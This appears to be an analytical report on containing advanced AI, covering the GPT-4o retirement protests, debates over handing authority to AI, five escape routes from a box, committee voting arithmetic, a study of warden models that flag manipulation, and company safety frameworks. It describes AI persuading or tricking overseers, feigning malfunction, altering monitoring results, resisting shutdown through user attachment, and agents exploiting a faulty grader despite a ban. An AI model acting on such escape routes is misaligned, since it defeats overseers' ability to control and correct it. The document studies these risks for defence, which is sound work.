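When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. Many users complained on Reddit and X and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Some had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and others preferred its style. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

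The protests over GPT-4o can be explained without assuming that the model had a plan. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' reactions, many users liked the result, and they protested when the company took it away. GPT-4o probably helped to write some of the protests, since people who used it for everything else would have used it for that too. It also tended to agree with its users, so it may well have encouraged those who told it they wanted to save it. Some people have since described the model as having "resisted shutdown" by getting its followers to fight for it. That is an interpretation, and it is partly inaccurate because OpenAI had not shut the model down and developers could use it throughout. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o pursued a common goal across separate conversations.

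The users had no control over GPT-4o, but they had money and could complain in public. OpenAI decided keeping them was worth the cost of running an older model. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

Many people who campaigned for GPT-4o got something they valued from it and acted to keep it, which fits Binder's view that most persuasion works through mutual benefit. It would be wrong to assume that they were all manipulated. More worryingly, a model's aims may not matter much. If companies keep the models that people become attached to and retire the rest, the surviving models will be good at winning attachment whether or not any of them tried to survive. A later model that did want to avoid retirement could use the same attachment deliberately. However, a confined AI with a handful of overseers has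 no customers to put pressure on its makers.

### Access that the AI never asked for

People have given AI most of its control without any campaign to persuade them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and is speeding up work on the next model. An AI needs access to the code and a way to run it to do this work. Yudkowsky's imaginary prisoner had to talk somebody into providing these. Likewise, people who want an AI assistant to answer their email have to give it access to their account.

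An AI isn't persuading people if it only does its work and lets them draw their own conclusions. But good work is evidence of trustworthiness, and people give more access to systems they trust. An AI that worked well to get access would look the same as one that worked well without that aim, at least until it used the access for something else.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about a slower version of the same thing. He fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). People might then still have every formal power to refuse but no basis for using it.

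### Should people ever hand over decisions on purpose?

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show they are safer than human drivers.

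Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei favoured letting AI take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

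Rivals took the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many in the industry expect a handover, and calls this expectation the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

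Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might be right to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

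The distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable for cars and drugs, but oversight involves both. Checking whether an agent's next command is dangerous is a task, and AI now does it by default for many Claude Code users, apparently better than the developers who used to do it. This check is also one of the ways people keep control. A company could automate one such task after another, each for good reasons, without ever deciding that AI should govern anything.

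The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar weakness. People can count accidents, and a city can take the cars off the road if the numbers get worse. It is much harder to count the mistakes of a system that makes decisions because it understands them better than the people checking it, and such a system might be difficult to remove. As far as anyone has reported, no AI took part in this argument. If people handed over authority because they had come to think it right, that would not show that an AI can persuade a determined opponent.

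### The overseer who has decided to refuse

None of these cases involves a person who had firmly resolved to deny an AI something and then gave in. Lemoine was testing LaMDA's language and had not promised to keep it confined. Customers persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn to simplify a product, not to contain a danger. Most of the voters who ignored a campaign's chatbot never read its arguments, so they were not resisting them. The field evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a resolved overseer either to hold out or to give in.

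Evidence from outside the laboratory is more informative about the people around the overseer than about the overseer. A tester with no authority can bring in a lawyer and the press, and customers can get a company to reverse a decision in a day. Managers can also connect the AI to the company's systems to speed up work, and the overseer may have no say in it.

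## Which routes must a containment scheme block?

A manager who connects an AI to the company's systems gives it much of what the confined AI in Yudkowsky's role-play tries to get, though this wouldn't count as a win in the role-play. A game's rules can exclude such a move, but the people who run a containment scheme have to make it impossible, detect it in time to stop it, or make sure it does no harm.

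Removing the network hardware from a computer makes some actions impossible. Having someone read a log every hour makes others detectable, if an hour is soon enough. Letting an agent work on a copy of the data that its overseers can discard makes many mistakes harmless. But an instruction not to go online works only if the AI is willing to obey it, and 14 of the 38 Google DeepMind agents that knew about the faulty grader used it despite the ban on cheating.

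### Five routes

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, map the ways containment can fail using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could cause it. In their tree, containment of a superintelligence fails if its developers never use any or if the AI escapes. Developers might not use containment because they can't contain the AI, because they don't believe containment would work, or because they want the AI to gain power. The AI might escape, in examples they cite from Bostrom, by persuading or tricking gatekeepers, by interacting with the outside world in ways the designers didn't anticipate, or by pretending to malfunction so that people temporarily switch off the containment.

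Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, approached the problem from computer security and paid more attention to the staff. They warned that an employee might release the AI for ideological reasons, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. The AI's messages might also reach people who don't realise that a harmless-looking action, such as plugging something in, could free it.

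Together, the two accounts suggest five routes:

1. The overseer's mind: the AI persuades someone who has the power to release it.
2. Other people: the AI influences colleagues, managers, customers or strangers, who put pressure on the overseer or act without them.
3. Outputs that act once used: somebody follows the AI's advice or runs its program, with effects they didn't foresee.
4. Hardware and software: the AI acts directly on the machine, the network or the surroundings.
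5. Voluntary release: people give the AI access for reasons of their own, or never contain it at all.

The AI-box experiment tested only the first route. The routes overlap. An AI that pretends to malfunction exploits a person's beliefs, although that person never decides to free the AI. Tampering with a machine can also help an AI persuade people. Babcock and colleagues point out that disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't protect the tests and monitoring systems that run on it, so an AI might alter the results its overseers rely on. They also found that every major product for isolating software had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

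### Adding up the routes

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought most of them too uncertain, but invented numbers can illustrate how the routes combine. Suppose that over some period an AI has a 1% chance of persuading its overseer, a 10% chance of escaping through a channel nobody foresaw, and a 20% chance of being released voluntarily. If these chances are independent, the box has a 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 71%, chance of holding and about a 29% chance of failing.

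| Route that the scheme blocks completely | Chance that the box still fails |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7% |
| Persuasion | 28.0% |
| Unforeseen channel | 20.8% |
| Voluntary release | 10.9% |

A perfect defence against persuasion would lower the risk by less than one percentage point, while halving the chance of voluntary release would lower it by nearly nine. The commenter who argued with Shulman was right that if there is a 1% chance of persuasion, no other safeguard can bring the total risk below 1%. But every other route also sets a minimum, and the minimum for voluntary release is twenty times as high here.

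The order of priorities depends entirely on the numbers, and people who disagree about superintelligence will choose different ones. Someone who accepts the strong claim would put persuasion's chance of success close to 100% for any AI that can talk to its overseers, so improving the other defences would be almost pointless until it can no longer talk to them. Someone who accepts only the weak claim may well think the money should go to computer security and management.

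Whether the failures are independent has a limited effect on the total. It could be as low as 20%, the largest single figure, if the failures tend to happen together, for instance because the same careless companies suffer all of them. It rises to 31%, the sum of the figures, if they never happen together.

### Three overseers

The role-play doesn't allow a committee to make the decision, but a real scheme can use one. Suppose it has three overseers, and the AI has a 0.2 chance of persuading each.

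| Who must agree to a release | If the chances are independent | If one argument moves all three alike |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Any two | 0.104 | 0.2 |
| Any one | 0.488 | 0.2 |

With independent overseers, the voting rule changes the risk about sixtyfold. With overseers who all respond to the same argument, requiring agreement gains nothing.

Real committees would be somewhere in between, but even a little similarity makes it much more likely that every member gives in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has an argument that would persuade anyone on the committee. Otherwise, each member gives in independently with probability 1/9, which keeps each person's overall chance at 0.2. The probability that all three give in is then about 0.10, more than twelve times the figure for independent members. Adding members can't bring it below 0.10, because the universal argument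 would persuade them too.

Making the committee's members more different from one another is therefore more useful than adding members. They could come from different professions and employers, and vote before they discuss the case, so that the first member the AI persuades can't influence the other votes. One member could see only test results and never read anything the AI has written, though a colleague could still persuade that member by repeating the AI's arguments.

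Requiring all three members to approve a release guards against persuasion, but it also delays the release of an AI that really is safe. If each member would correctly approve a safe AI nine times in ten, all three would approve it only 73% of the time. That delay is probably acceptable, but the same rule would work badly for shutdown. If all three had to agree to shut the AI down, it would need to dissuade only one of them, and would succeed with probability 0.49. If any one member can shut it down, the AI has to dissuade all three, and its chance drops to 0.008.

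### Defences against persuasion and what they cost

An overseer who can end the conversation without giving a reason will at least not release the AI just to get out of an unpleasant conversation. But the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were free to leave and typically stayed for several exchanges, so a fixed time limit may work better than relying on the overseer to leave. With either measure, the makers lose some of the work they built the AI to do, and a true warning from the AI may go unread.

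The makers can also decide in advance what evidence would justify a release. If they write down the threshold before the first conversation and give the overseer no authority to change it, the AI can't get the overseer to lower it by offering something such as a cure. However, the overseer also can't act on a good reason that nobody anticipated. During a real epidemic, people would want to change the rule, and the AI could try to persuade whoever has the power to do so. The makers can keep that person away from the AI and require a waiting period, which makes persuasion harder but still possible.

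Restricting the AI's output is the most drastic option. Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by what they cost the developers:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient | Firewalls, virtual machines |
| Medium | Modest, within the same order of magnitude | Extra supervision in real time, tested with drills; stopping the AI from collecting information about researchers between runs |
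| Heavy | Very high | A small number of yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them |

Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry only about a million different messages, far fewer than a single paragraph can. That leaves very little room for an argument, but also little room for useful work. An answer can still do harm without any rhetoric if someone acts on it, such as a false "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe.

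Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence, and expected that a developer who used heavy containment would fall behind competitors. They saw containment as a way to test AIs until people can build ones that don't need it, rather than as a long-term solution. They also worried that if a scheme was too awkward, a researcher might break something essential to get around its limits. With the invented numbers from before, if strict limits on output eliminated the 1% chance of persuasion but frustrated people enough to raise the chance of voluntary release from 20% to 25%, the total risk would rise from 29% to 32.5%.

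Separating roles, so that nobody who talks to the AI has the power to release it, is easier. Google had roughly this arrangement when LaMDA convinced Lemoine, who couldn't release it. The drawback is that the people who decide know less and depend on reports from colleagues who may be sincere but may already have been persuaded by the AI.

Only a few people need to deal directly with a contained AI, so its makers can choose and train them carefully. Babcock and colleagues thought this made the problem easier than ordinary office security, which has to cover everyone in a large company, but they added that those few people "could be exposed to extremely clever trickery". Screening can exclude people who already want to free the AI, but nobody knows how to screen for resistance to a persuader that doesn't exist yet.

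### A second AI that warns the overseer

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a defence in which a second language model, the "warden", reads a person's conversation with an AI and privately warns the person if it detects manipulation. The warden can't see the AI's hidden reasoning or block its messages, and the person can ignore the warnings.

Each of the 120 participants had four conversations with an AI and made a decision during or after each one. They hired one of two candidates, chose a business strategy to present to a board, picked a fund to invest in, and decided what access to give a coding agent. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or to let it read and change everything in their home directory. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and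 the rest had none.

The AI with a hidden goal got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board meeting and 19 for hiring, though the hiring reduction could have been chance. These success rates include people who would have made the same choice without pressure, so they overstate how many the AI persuaded.

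The warden also made people warier of honest AIs, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. When an honest AI discussed the merits of two job candidates, the warden too often mistook this for steering. In the file-access conversations, people with a warden were less willing to grant even justified requests. Instead of refusing outright, they usually offered something narrower, such as access to particular files, which would be an improvement in a containment scheme.

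The researchers then ran over 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models stood in for the participants. Wardens cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens no more capable than the model they were protecting cut it to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for wardens as capable as the adversary. The result for weaker wardens matters because the overseers of a superintelligence would have only weaker AIs to help them. But these wardens were at most one generation of commercial models behind their adversaries, a much smaller gap than the one between any present AI and a superintelligence. The simulated participants were also poor stand-ins, since no single model predicted real people's behavior well.

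An overseer would probably benefit less than these participants, because an overseer's job is to assume that the AI might be manipulative. The researchers made half the conversations honest so that participants wouldn't assume it was. In the simulations, telling the listener to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, though several other wardens did better. A 30% failure rate would also be far too high for a release that nobody can reverse.

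The warden has to read the AI's words to judge them, so a sufficiently capable AI might persuade the warden too. The warden's false alarms could also wear people down. Babcock and colleagues had the same worry about tripwires, automatic monitors that shut an AI down when something looks wrong. They thought developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to go off for no reason.

Wachowiak and colleagues had each participant talk to a manipulative AI twice, and in one of the conversations they gave the AI a profile of the person's personality and knowledge. The profile made no significant difference, although the study may have been too small to detect one. Larger experiments by Hackenburg's team also found that a short file on the listener adds little. So far, there isn't much evidence for keeping information about the researchers away from the AI, as the 2017 guidelines suggest.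 The guidelines also suggest withholding books on psychology and negotiation. Babcock and colleagues recognised that this conflicts with teaching an AI what people value, because an AI that learns what people care about also learns what might persuade them.

### Can anyone prove that a box will hold?

All these measures leave some risk, so it would be better to have a program that inspects an AI and decides whether running it is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no such program is possible in general. They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can take every possible program and its input and always work out correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Their argument then goes as follows:

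1. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and write a new program around it. The new program runs *T* in isolation and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and is harmless if *T* runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. No program can do this for every *T*, so the checker can't exist.

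The proof is valid, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act whenever there isn't. By this definition, leaving the AI switched off wouldn't count as containing it, because that would prevent harmless actions too. Overseers don't need the second condition. They could use a checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe, including many harmless ones, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

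The proof also requires the new program to be able to do something harmful once *T* finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues simply assume that the AI has such an operation. A box is an attempt to remove those operations. If the AI can only display text, whether it has a harmful operation depends on how its readers react. This is again the question about persuasion, which computability theory does not help answer.

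A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. One of the paper's examples is the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how many symbols a very simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. No procedure can answer this for every number of states. When the paper came out, nobody knew the answer for five states, partly because about 40 of the machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

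Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified, in areas such as train scheduling. But they object that it works only for highly restricted programs. A superintelligence would run in a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. If people restricted it enough to verify it, they couldn't use it against epidemics or poverty.

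That is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. It also concerns verifying the AI, and the overseers might instead verify the box, since the software that controls what leaves a machine can be small and simple even if the AI inside is complicated. Such a proof would cover one part of one route, and only if the hardware behaved as the proof assumed.

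The theorem applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and concede that computability theory can't show whether it would.

### What company safety frameworks cover

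Several leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they would consider dangerous in a model and what they would do about each. Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its list in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where the change is reasonably likely to add harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

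Google recommends "security level 2+" for a model that reaches its threshold for manipulation. It recommends the same level for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The security measures, such as background checks and teams that look for disloyal insiders, are meant to stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it. Google gives two reasons for not going higher: manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons are plausible for propaganda, but neither applies to an overseer who might be persuaded to release an AI in one afternoon, before society had heard about it.

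Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm others. An AI that manipulated its own overseers would come under a separate heading, "stealth and situational awareness". That threshold applies when a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's risk assessments at that level consider risky uses inside the company, but the threshold's definition doesn't mention persuasion. Google could therefore test whether a model manipulates the public and whether it evades monitoring without ever testing whether it can persuade Google's own staff.

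The manipulation tests resemble the experiments on persuasion. In the tests Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign each person to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or no AI. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. They assess both how well the model manipulates and how readily it tries. When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), a representative said the company was tracking the ability and had developed new tests, which can show that a safeguard is needed but don't provide one.

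Google was still running these assessments in October 2026, when it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The report includes external testing for manipulation and gives the subject more pages than either cyberattacks or weapons. Google itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A commentary on the April version of the company's safety framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

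OpenAI has gone in the opposite direction. Its first framework tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the number to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI announced that it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal, while others praised the framework's clearer categories. The April 2025 version was apparently still in force in July 2026, when ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) recorded that OpenAI's safety page referred to it.

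OpenAI's investigations and its restrictions on campaigning protect the public from the company's customers. Of the three measures, only the Model Spec concerns how a model treats the people who oversee it. Training may get a model to follow the Model Spec, but if that training fails, the document does not block any route around oversight.
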